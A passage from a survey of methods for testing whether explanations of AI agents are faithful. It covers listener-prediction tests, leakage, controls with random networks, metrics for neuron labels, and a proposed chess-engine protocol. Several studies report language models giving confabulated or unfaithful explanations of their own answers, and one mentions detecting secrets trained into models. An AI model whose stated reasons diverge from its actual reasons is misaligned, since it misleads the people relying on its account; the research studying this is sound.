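| A description written from the concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Optimal play by Stockfish | 0.877 | 0.877 |

For o3, the description written from the tree closed three quarters of the gap between unaided and optimal play, and the raw tree closed about 90% of it. Putting the tree into words therefore preserves most of its useful information. When o3 wrote the descriptions, revising them made up the difference, but when gpt-oss-120b revised its own, o3's score fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In one puzzle that Black was winning, the revised text advised Black to accept that the game was essentially lost.

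The concepts made almost no difference to o3. A player given a word like "fork" still has to work out which piece should go where. The weaker player improved a lot with o3's descriptions of the concepts, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had added some move suggestions from its own knowledge of chess, not from the engine. Such suggestions can be wrong. For one puzzle, both models, given only the concepts, recommended capturing with the queen, when the only legal capture was with the king.

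### A rule that works until the opponent does something else

The test tries several replies because a strategy can look sound against the expected replies and fail against others. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The player using crosses moves second and follows a rule: win if possible, otherwise block a win, otherwise take the centre, a corner or a side, in that order of preference.

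If the opponent starts in the centre, the rule leads to a draw. But suppose the opponent starts in the top left corner. Crosses takes the centre, and the opponent takes the bottom right corner. Crosses has no winning move and nothing to block, so under the rule it takes a corner, for instance the top right. The opponent now takes the last corner, which blocks crosses and threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row. Crosses can block only one of these, so it loses. Taking a side instead of a corner on the previous turn would have avoided this loss.

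A listener who had seen only games that start in the centre would have no reason to doubt the rule. Similarly, a description of a chess strategy can seem better than it is when the test includes too few of the opponent's replies. On another set of 30 puzzles, from a chess book, o3 scored 0.722 for playing optimally from a description when the test included only the engine's top reply, and 0.619 when it included up to three. The untested replies may include a stronger refutation, so even the lower score could be too high.

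Longer strategies are also harder to describe completely. In one puzzle, allowing five replies instead of one increased the number of moves in the tree from 3 to 11, but the description only roughly doubled in length, which is good compression. In longer puzzles, however, the language model sometimes left out whole branches, and a reader can't tell which ones are missing.

The scores also depend on how the player uses the text. Cui and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Xiangqi (Chinese chess), a game language models have less knowledge of. Given the raw tree, o3 scored 0.453, while optimal play would have scored 0.651. A player that looked up its moves in the tree should have come much closer to optimal. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treats the tree as a hint and still relies on its own ability. Even a perfectly accurate description can therefore get a low score if the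 player uses it poorly.

Cui and colleagues treat a description as faithful if it preserves the engine's choices well enough for a player to repeat them. This standard covers part of the engine's policy and has little to do with why the engine chooses its moves. In one puzzle, o3's description has Black capture the knight on d6 with the king, but the piece on d6 is a rook. A player who follows the description still makes the right move, so the mistake does not affect the test result.

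### Hiding the move

Descriptions that name the moves make it easy for a listener to copy them. Hase and colleagues call this *leakage*. To detect it, they show the listener the explanation without the input. If the listener can still name the agent's output, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, and average the two:

adjusted gain = ½ (gain with leakage + gain without leakage)

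If 80 of 100 comments name the engine's move and raise the listener's accuracy by 50 points, while the other 20 have no effect, the ordinary gain is 40 points and the adjusted gain is 25. All of the adjusted gain comes from comments that give the move away, so it helps to look at the two groups separately as well. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. In two collections of explanations written by people, their listener model could predict the answer from the explanation alone about 85% and 97% of the time.

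Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, removes the leak instead. Language models chose moves in 200 endgame puzzles and explained their choices, so the explainer is also the agent. A program then deleted the move and other direct hints from each explanation. A second model, the decoder, predicted the move from the position and the remaining text. *Move recoverability* is the share of explanations for which the decoder predicted the correct move.

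When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, it recovered its chosen move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of the explanation. It named the puzzle's correct solution only 6% to 9% of the time. So the explanations seem to point to the move the model chose, even when that move is bad, as faithful explanations should. But a model given the same position twice may choose the same move twice. Two other decoders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, recovered only 6% to 10% of the chosen moves.

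Parfenova ran controls with these two decoders on 50 of the puzzles, using three explanations for each puzzle. The table shows how often the decoders named the chosen move.

| What the decoder receives | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and explanation, moves hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
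| Board and explanation, moves and all squares hidden | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the benefit disappears once the moves are hidden, and the small remaining advantage over the board alone could be chance. Some of the drop occurs because the decoders often returned no readable move, which Parfenova counted as a failure. Llama returned a readable move for 88% of the full explanations but only 44% of those with hidden moves. Even among the readable answers, its success rate would fall from about 77% to 17%.

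A fluent explanation of the wrong puzzle can make a listener less likely to find the right answer. In a related experiment, another model ranked every legal move by how likely it thought each was. With only the board, it put the correct move in its top three in 42% of the puzzles. When it also read a short explanation of a different puzzle, this fell to 26%.

Recoverability tests whether the text singles out a move, which isn't quite the same as whether the text is true. Suppose the club player's engine moved the rook to stop the knight fork. The comment "it takes over the open file before Black can" makes the move easy to recover, although the reason is false. "It stops a knight fork" is true, but may fit three different moves. Hiding words can also remove part of a real reason. For example, the stricter method deletes terms for promotion, but promoting a pawn may be the whole point of a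 move in an endgame.

### Predicting a language model's answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues tested whether 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain their own answers in ways that help other models predict their answers to similar questions. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five other models predict the first model's answer for this second patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

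Using existing records avoids the medically impossible patients that changing features automatically can create. It also keeps the second case similar enough to the first that the stated reasons still apply. The full test has 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, which also cover topics like income, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas.

All 18 models' explanations made predictions more accurate. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which eliminated 35% of the errors. This share ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 37% for the best. Larger models did better within two families of open models, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend.

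The explanations could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five listeners predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations *highly misleading*, and GPT-5.2's explanation in the dilemma with four men and four women is one of them. Some of the others may have been hard cases, because the count doesn't exclude cases where the listeners would also have been wrong without the explanation.

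The averages combine very different results across topics. Explanations removed 43% of the errors in predictions about diabetes but only 6% in moral dilemmas. Explanations of Gemma-3-12B's moral choices increased listeners' errors by 30%. A good average gain therefore doesn't show that an explanation will help someone understand why a model made an ethical decision.

### How much another model's explanation helps

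To test whether any sensible explanation would work just as well, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements worked slightly less well in all five families, removing 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for a model's own explanations.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave their job. GPT-5.2 gave the employee's short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude mentioned the low salary, junior position, age and education. A second employee had been at the company longer and had more education. All five listeners predicted GPT-5.2's answer for this employee correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

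Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own reasons that outsiders lack. The small difference supports this, but the borrowed explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them were explaining their own answers and had no information about the agent. Most of the gain therefore can't depend on knowing what went on inside that agent.

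Some of the improvement probably comes from correcting the listeners' tendency to expect too many changes. When the agent gave the same answer in both cases, listeners wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. A firm argument for the original answer may reduce this error whether or not its reasons are the agent's.

A second AI system can therefore help people predict what the first system will do without having discovered why the first system does it. This is useful to people who only need the predictions.

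### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Patient records have a short list of features, and it is easy to see which might matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for less predictable cases in real conversations with language models. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, the model got the range of randomNum(10, 2) wrong, for instance giving it as 2 to 9 when it is actually 2 to 11. An investigating model generated the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" were causing the mistake, and tested it by changing them to "a" and "b". The mistake then occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

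The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a given edit would change the agent's behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The investigating model had also identified the edits that made no difference as promising, so a listener can't rule them out as obviously irrelevant. The questions therefore come close to testing the explanation on cases where a good alternative explanation would lead to a different prediction.

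Karvonen and colleagues used these questions to evaluate three tools that read an agent's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a small number of labelled features. The listener, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the answers from the conversation alone or with help from one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions for either agent, and using GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro as the listener didn't change the result.

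The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. For the same reason, an explainer that finds the knight fork in Leela's activations may add little for a player who can already see the fork on the board and wants to know whether the engine would have chosen a different move without it.

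These tools have done better at finding secrets that researchers had trained into a model. A hidden word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation, while the causes of everyday mistakes are usually visible there. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the listener change the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The tools may be more useful to someone who can experiment.

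In the same study, the researchers trained two small models to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. With the same training data, each model could predict the other as well as the other could predict itself. This is a reason not to rely on the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. It doesn't directly contradict their result, because their models wrote explanations without special training and most of them were larger.

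### A listener who already knows the answer

Language models can serve as listeners in many tests at little cost, but their existing knowledge of the subject may let them predict correctly without the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of simple text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a listener that always gave the correct profession would score 50%.

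On several datasets, listeners scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the possible labels. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without learning anything about it. Explanations raised these scores only slightly. One method described the concept behind the label "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave academic terms such as "professor" and treated them as evidence against the label. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, listeners averaged exactly the same score with both methods.

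One remedy is to replace the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1", so that the listener can't solve the task on its own. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that deliberately revealed only what the labels meant, for example that Class 1 was "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method despite containing no information about how the classifier worked, so with neutral labels an explanation can score well just by revealing their meanings.

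Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this as a baseline and using more cases where the agent makes mistakes. They tested only fairly small listeners that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models may make better use of explanations, though they are also more likely to answer correctly without them.

Such a test needs choices by the agent that the listener doesn't expect. Top chess engines make few mistakes that would serve this purpose, but they often surprise people. A position like the one in which AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 before retreating it to e3 would work well, because general chess knowledge leads most players to move it to e3 at once.

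### Right predictions from wrong reasons

A listener can also predict correctly from a false account, even without a leak or previous knowledge. When GPT-4 explained the rescue agents that walked a fixed route, it often predicted their next step but almost never identified the route. Karvonen and colleagues present their explanations only as claims about behaviour, not about what the model computes.

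A failed prediction is not conclusive either. In the chess experiment, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.602 even when given the engine's actual moves. Before rejecting an explanation because a listener predicted badly, a researcher would need to check that the same listener can use an explanation known to be correct.

In the example of the 100 positions, the account that the engine stops knight forks predicted every move correctly, but it could still be wrong about how the engine chooses its moves. The network might have learned only to avoid placing its king and queen where a single knight could attack both, whether or not the opponent has a knight that can get there. The opponent had such a knight in all 100 positions, so both accounts predict the same moves. To find out which is right, someone would have to remove the knight and see whether the engine still avoids those squares.

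## Testing an explanation with controls and interventions

To test an explanation that names the opponent's knight, the tester removes the knight from the club player's test positions and checks whether the agent's choice changes. Researchers can also change the agent and check whether the explanation changes. If an explainer writes the same comment about a strong engine and an untrained one, the comment can't depend on anything the strong engine learned.

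### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested a huge number of tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false findings.

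*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods that alter internal states have all produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, the researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive.

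Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these, but probes are a harder problem. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe may still detect words like "terrific". A copy of Leela with random weights would likewise carry information about where the pieces are, so a probe might detect knight forks better than chance even though the network hasn't been trained on chess.

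The paper therefore proposes comparing a result with what the same method finds in random networks, not with guessing. The researcher calculates a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on B random versions of it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none matches the trained network and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does.

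The researchers applied this test with 100 random networks. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In another language model, probes for the locations of places passed in the final layers, although much of the geographical information was already in the vectors representing the input words.

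Labels written by a language model can fail in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled the resulting features, and the researchers scored how well each label predicted where its feature was active. In the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

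These labels may well be correct. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, and "responds to the word 'river'" can be a true description of such a feature. A feature can therefore score highly even if the model didn't learn it. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so this problem may be less serious for game engines.

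This control may be unfair to an explainer that reads Leela's activations, because activations from a random network look unlike those it was trained on. Its comments could stop making sense for that reason alone. A fairer test would train a second explainer on the random network from the start. If readers found its comments just as convincing, their approval would not be evidence that the first explainer had found Leela's reasons.

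*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Its broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e implies)]

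where q is a question such as "What does the engine play if the knight is on a different square?", D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E is the average over all the questions. If several incompatible explanations have equally low error, the researchers should report all of them. The formula doesn't say which questions to ask, and someone who asks only easy ones can make a favoured explanation look good.

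### Scores that miss a wrong label

A control is useful only if the score can detect a bad explanation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to grade labels for neurons. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. It is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

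*Recall* is the share of neuron-activating pictures that fit the label. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 although it is too broad. *Precision* is the share of label-fitting pictures that activate the neuron. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 although it is too narrow. *Intersection over union* is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

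The researchers turned the example into two sanity checks. The *missing labels test* randomly removes a correct label from half of the inputs it applies to. The *extra labels test* adds the label to random inputs until it covers twice as many. A sound score should drop in both tests. The table shows how often scores dropped for real neurons and similar units in image and language models.

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when there are extra labels |
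|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half the sample from the most active inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed: ordinary correlation, intersection over union, cosine similarity, F1 and AUPRC. Most of the failures occur because neurons are often active on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 inputs and a label covers those 10 plus 10 wrong ones. The label's accuracy is still 99.9%, but its intersection over union falls to 0.5.

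The fourth row applies to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons, because those labels were also scored on a mix of random passages and the passages that most activated each neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think this scoring method explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring labels. In a separate test on neurons whose function was known, ordinary correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones better than the other scores did.

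The same mistake is easy to make with chess commentary. A grader who checks a comment only against moves the engine played measures something like recall, and a comment such as "it improves the position" will fit every one of those moves. The grader also needs to check the comment against moves the engine rejected.

### Giving the explainer a different agent

An explainer that knows a lot about the subject can write a good answer without learning anything from the agent. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two kinds of explainer that put a language model's activations into words. One, called LIT, is trained to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a model without such training.

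The first control removed the activations. The test questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods and asked for facts such as a country's currency. For Llama 3, LIT answered 64% correctly on average, and so did a copy of Llama 3 given only the text. For a second model, Ministral, LIT answered 61% correctly and the text-only copy 68%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show whether an explainer can read an agent's knowledge.

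The researchers then taught an agent facts about invented people, which the explainer could not have learned. In one version, each person's attributes, such as country and favourite food, matched what their name suggested. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third they made up both the names and the attributes. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. The agent had learned the facts, but the explainer apparently inferred its answers from the names.

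The most revealing test swapped the roles, so that the explainer had learned the invented facts and the agent had not. A faithful explainer should have scored zero. LIT gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, compared with 15% to 33% when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for some of these answers, but they clearly didn't depend much on what the agent knew.

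These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and questions with short answers. Later activation oracles have sometimes named words that an agent had learned to hide, so activations can give the explainer information it would otherwise lack. For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest choosing questions that the two models answer differently and checking whether the agent's activations change the explainer's answer.

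The equivalent test in chess keeps the position and the move the same but replaces the engine. If the comment stays the same although the two engines have different reasons for the move, it doesn't depend on those reasons. A changed comment is harder to interpret, because the explainer may be responding to an irrelevant difference between the engines. To rule this out, someone has to know how the engines' reasons differ.

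### Agents whose strategy is known

The simplest way to know an agent's reasons is to build them in, as Zhang and colleagues did with their rescue agents. Comparing an explanation with those reasons can directly refute the explainer. But the test needs at least two agents with different strategies, because GPT-4 often described the rescuing agents correctly without any record of their behaviour.

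Writing agents by hand limits the test to simple agents. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) instead gets the right answers from a model checker, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a system to establish exactly what can happen in it. If the explanation for a robot's left turn is that going straight risked a fall, a model checker could calculate the probability of a fall after each action. The paper argues that results from such a controlled setting indicate how much to trust the same language models where nobody can check their explanations.

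That argument is reasonable for failures, because an explainer that misdescribes a small, fully known world is unlikely to do better in a large, unknown one. Success in a small world is weaker evidence of success in a large one, because small worlds are easier to describe. A model checker can also confirm that going straight was dangerous, but not that the network turned left because of the danger.

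### Changing what the explanation names

To find out whether the danger mattered, someone has to remove it and see what the agent does. When Atrey and colleagues did this with game-playing agents, they changed the game itself instead of painting over parts of the screen, so that the agent would receive an image the game could have produced. Language models pose a similar difficulty, because deleting a word can leave a text unlike any in their training data. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training their model on texts with words blanked out.

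In the club player's position, it is better to move the opponent's knight to a square from which it can't reach the fork than to take it off the board. Removing the knight would also put the player a piece ahead, and the engine might change its move for that reason. The tester should separately make a change of similar size that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as moving a different piece. If the engine abandons the rook move both times, the result doesn't support the explanation.

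An unchanged move isn't conclusive either. Suppose the rook move stops the fork and also takes over the open file, and the engine would play it for either reason alone:

| Fork threatened | File open | Engine's move |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rook move |
| No | Yes | Rook move |
| Yes | No | Rook move |
| No | No | Takes the pawn |

Someone who removes only the fork will see the same move and wrongly conclude that the fork didn't matter. It takes all four versions to show that either reason is enough on its own.

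*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the corresponding point for a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If the researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, which suggests that it comes from A alone. Switching off A instead supports B alone equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which wouldn't happen if it came from B alone. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.

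The researchers in this example knew which two units to test, but a large network can contain many backup routes that become active only in some situations, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers can still learn things by changing internal states that they could not learn by changing the board, such as whether the Hex agent used its representation of dead cells. One such test is to edit a description and feed the difference back into the agent, as in the experiment with the rhyming couplet.

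### When the right verdict is inside but not in the text

Someone could also try to make explanations faithful through training. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained language models to write a short rationale followed by a claim that a program can check, such as "White is winning" or "this proof is valid". While a model processes the rationale, it produces activations for every word. The researchers averaged these and trained a simple classifier to predict the checking program's verdict from the average. The model and the classifier learned together, by reducing

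L = L_LM + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_cons

The first term is the usual next-word prediction error, the second is the error in the claim, and the third is the classifier's error, which trains the model to represent the verdict while it processes the rationale. The question is whether the rationale then describes the right reasons.

To find out, they used a series of increasingly demanding checks:

| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
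|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? | The model reaches the right verdict | The rationale may be an afterthought |
| Can the classifier read the verdict? | The information is there | The model may not use it |
| Does the classifier follow a rationale swapped in from another example? | It depends on this part of the text | It may only recognise stock phrases |
| Does it fail with random labels or the wrong part of the text? | The result isn't due to the classifier's flexibility alone | The text may still be wrong |
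| Does replacing the activations change the claim? | They influence the claim | The size of the effect depends on the baseline |
| Does the generated text describe the right thing? | The explanation is accurate | The model may have reached its claim another way |

The method did well on the early checks. In an artificial task with eight possible hidden states, a model trained without the third term always wrote the correct claim, but the classifier identified the verdict from its rationale only 9% of the time, no better than guessing. When the model was trained with the third term, the classifier was always right. The researchers then replaced the activations for one rationale with those for another. The claim matched the replacement rationale in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for the model trained without the third term. These figures come from a network with only two layers and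 64 pairs of examples per version.

Another test concerned whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a proof. The researchers paired correct proofs with rationales that called them faulty, and faulty proofs with rationales that called them correct. A classifier that read the rationale agreed with its verdict every time, even though that verdict was always wrong. So the verdict in these activations can be just the one stated in the rationale, whether or not it is right.

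A fact-checking test showed that the highest score can come from a shortcut. A classifier that could see the statement being checked was right about 84% of the time, while one that saw only the evidence was right about 44% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the evidence, the evidence-only classifier followed the new evidence 46% of the time, compared with 34% for the other classifier.

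The Go experiment used 3,748 positions from 954 games. KataGo supplied Black's chance of winning, which the researchers divided into ten classes of about ten percentage points each. The classifier identified the correct class from the commentary's activations 81.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% without the third term and 16.0% when trained on random labels. When the researchers replaced the commentary with one from another position, the classifier chose the new commentary's class 52% to 55% of the time and the original class about 14% of the time.

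The classifier could have reached 81% by reading the answer from the wording of the commentary, because the templates that produced the commentary in this run used KataGo's estimate of the winning chances. The comparison with 25.1% is also weak, because the classifier was untrained in that version. The two most extreme classes contained about 56% of the positions, so always guessing the more common of the two would be right at least 28% of the time. The experiment shows that activations can contain a detailed evaluation of a Go position, but it doesn't show that the comments explain KataGo's choices.

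The most important result comes from a test on computer code, in which the model made as many as 12 claims about a short program, such as how its running time grows with the length of the input. The classifier identified these properties correctly 98.6% of the time on average with the third term and 28.6% without it. But when the input was selection sort, a simple way to order a list, the model's explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", even though its separate claims about the program's running time and memory use were correct. For a program that tests whether a number is prime, the model described a search through a sorted list. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose explanations gave the right running time only about 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers.

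A better starting model didn't help, and neither did weighting the third term up to 10,000 times as heavily. The term rewards the model for having the right information in its activations, but not for writing that information down. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model on explanations that belonged to other programs, so false explanations were to be expected. The experiment shows that a model can give a false explanation even when the right information can be read almost perfectly from its activations, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary training.

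Ananthula and Kumarappan call an explanation unfaithful when it describes a different program from the claims, which is easier to establish than what caused the model's answer. The result is still a warning for chess explainers, because a probe could find "knight fork" in an explainer's activations while the explainer writes a comment about the open file.

### A protocol for a chess explainer

These tests are more informative together, because each rules out a different way for an unfaithful explanation to pass. The following design combines several of them and could be run on a chess explainer today. Its results are hypothetical.

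1. *Build two engines that differ in one respect.* Take an engine with handmade features, such as Stockfish 8, and make a copy in which king safety always counts as zero. Run both at the same fixed depth on a single processor thread, so that each always plays the same move in a given position. Call them the full engine and the king-blind engine.
2. *Find positions where they disagree.* Collect positions from different games in which the engines choose different moves and each rates its own choice at least 0.3 pawns higher than the other's. Leave out positions where either search finds a forced checkmate, because the king-blind engine can still calculate one. Arrange the remaining positions in random pairs.
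3. *Get the explanations.* For each pair, toss a coin to pick an engine. The explainer receives its usual access to that engine and explains its move in the first position. Nobody tells it that there are two engines. A program then deletes the names of moves and squares from the text.
4. *Ask a blind listener.* The listener reads the explanation without seeing the first position. They then see the second position and two moves, one from each engine, and pick the one they think the explained engine would play. Because of the coin toss, a listener who always picks the stronger move will be right about half the time.
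5. *Shuffle the explanations.* In a control condition, listeners answer the same questions after reading an explanation drawn at random from the whole pile. It reads just as well, but about half of the time it describes the wrong engine.

The number of answers needed depends on how large an effect the test should detect. If p₁ is the expected accuracy with the real explanations and p₂ the accuracy with the shuffled ones, each condition needs about

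n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The formula gives n = 167 for comparing 65% with 50%, and n = 385 for comparing 60% with 50%. If each person answers 20 questions, the first comparison requires at least 17 people in total across both conditions, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be alike. With a language model as the listener, researchers can repeat the shuffle 20 times and use the p-value formula for random networks. If the real explanations beat all 20 shuffles, p = 0.048.

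If the real explanations help listeners no more than the shuffled ones, the problem may be the listeners rather than the explanations. A third group should therefore get a correct explanation written by a person, such as "this engine ignores danger to its own king". If this doesn't help them either, researchers can't use the test to judge the explainer.

A good result up to this point would show that the explanations are useful, but not that they come from the engine's calculations. For example, when the king-blind engine exposes its king to win a pawn, an explainer that saw only the move could correctly describe what kind of engine it is.

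The final step therefore uses 100 positions where both engines play the *same* move, but where much of the full engine's preference for it comes from king safety. The explainer comments on the move twice, once with access to each engine. Raters who don't know which engine a comment is about mark whether it gives king safety as a reason. The results might look like this:

| Comments citing king safety: full engine | Comments citing king safety: king-blind engine | Conclusion |
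|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | The comments depend on the engine's reasons |
| 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | Confabulation |
| 10 of 100 | 8 of 100 | The explainer misses this reason |

Only positions where the two comments differ count as evidence. If there are 20 of these, the explainer must cite king safety for the full engine alone in at least 15 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An explainer with the results in the middle row would be right about the full engine 80% of the time, so it would look faithful if tested on that engine alone.

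Because Go engines have no handmade feature to switch off, researchers could instead continue training two copies of KataGo and show ring-shaped groups to only one. They would know how the training differed but would still have to check what each copy had learned, for example by testing whether it defends a ring in time.

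## What non-experts learn, and which errors they miss

A club player who reads a comment on the rook move has no second engine or set of shuffled comments to compare it with. The player may still like the comment, come to trust the engine or the explainer more, get better at predicting the engine's moves, or improve their own play. Most studies measure only some of these outcomes, and success on one doesn't reliably predict success on the others.

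### Liking an explanation and predicting from it

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations of rescue agents on 29 university students. The students watched an animation of an agent without knowing its strategy, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations from the decision tree's path and others from samples of the agent's behaviour. The rest came from a human expert or from a template that only wrote out the path.

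Students predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the template or no explanation. They did about as well with the path-based explanations as with the expert's, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The template contained the same path, so a bare list of conditions wasn't enough for these students. But part of the benefit may be leakage. If an explanation names the room an engineer is heading for, a reader can predict the next step without understanding the agent's general strategy.

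In a second task, the students compared explanations in pairs and rated which one was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. They had no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based explanations, although they had predicted much better with the path-based ones. They preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although the two had worked about equally well. These students' preferences were therefore a poor guide to which explanations helped them predict.

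Admoni and colleagues found a similar split among 192 online participants. The researchers compared their text summaries with highlight videos, which a program assembles from important moments in an agent's runs. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's full runs and then saw both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent.

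Each participant then received only one kind of summary and picked which of three short clips showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, but neither did significantly better than the other on any of the three agents. The paper's abstract describes the text as matching or surpassing the videos at this task, which overstates the result. For an agent that could see only a 3 × 3 area, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

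People can also underrate an explanation that helps them. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of simulated robots in which each robot acts on its own limited view. They compared separate flowcharts for each robot with a single summary of which robots do which tasks and which tasks must come before others. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They learned their scores before rating the two formats, yet rated the summary only slightly higher for completeness and not significantly higher for anything else, including trustworthiness. The researchers suspect that the flowcharts looked more familiar.

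### When understanding and trust rise together

Some explanations improve several outcomes at once. Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to find out why a simulated agent had failed to make coffee. The researchers had trained their agents in a world that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object in it. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava so participants couldn't rely on common sense. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have acted correctly.

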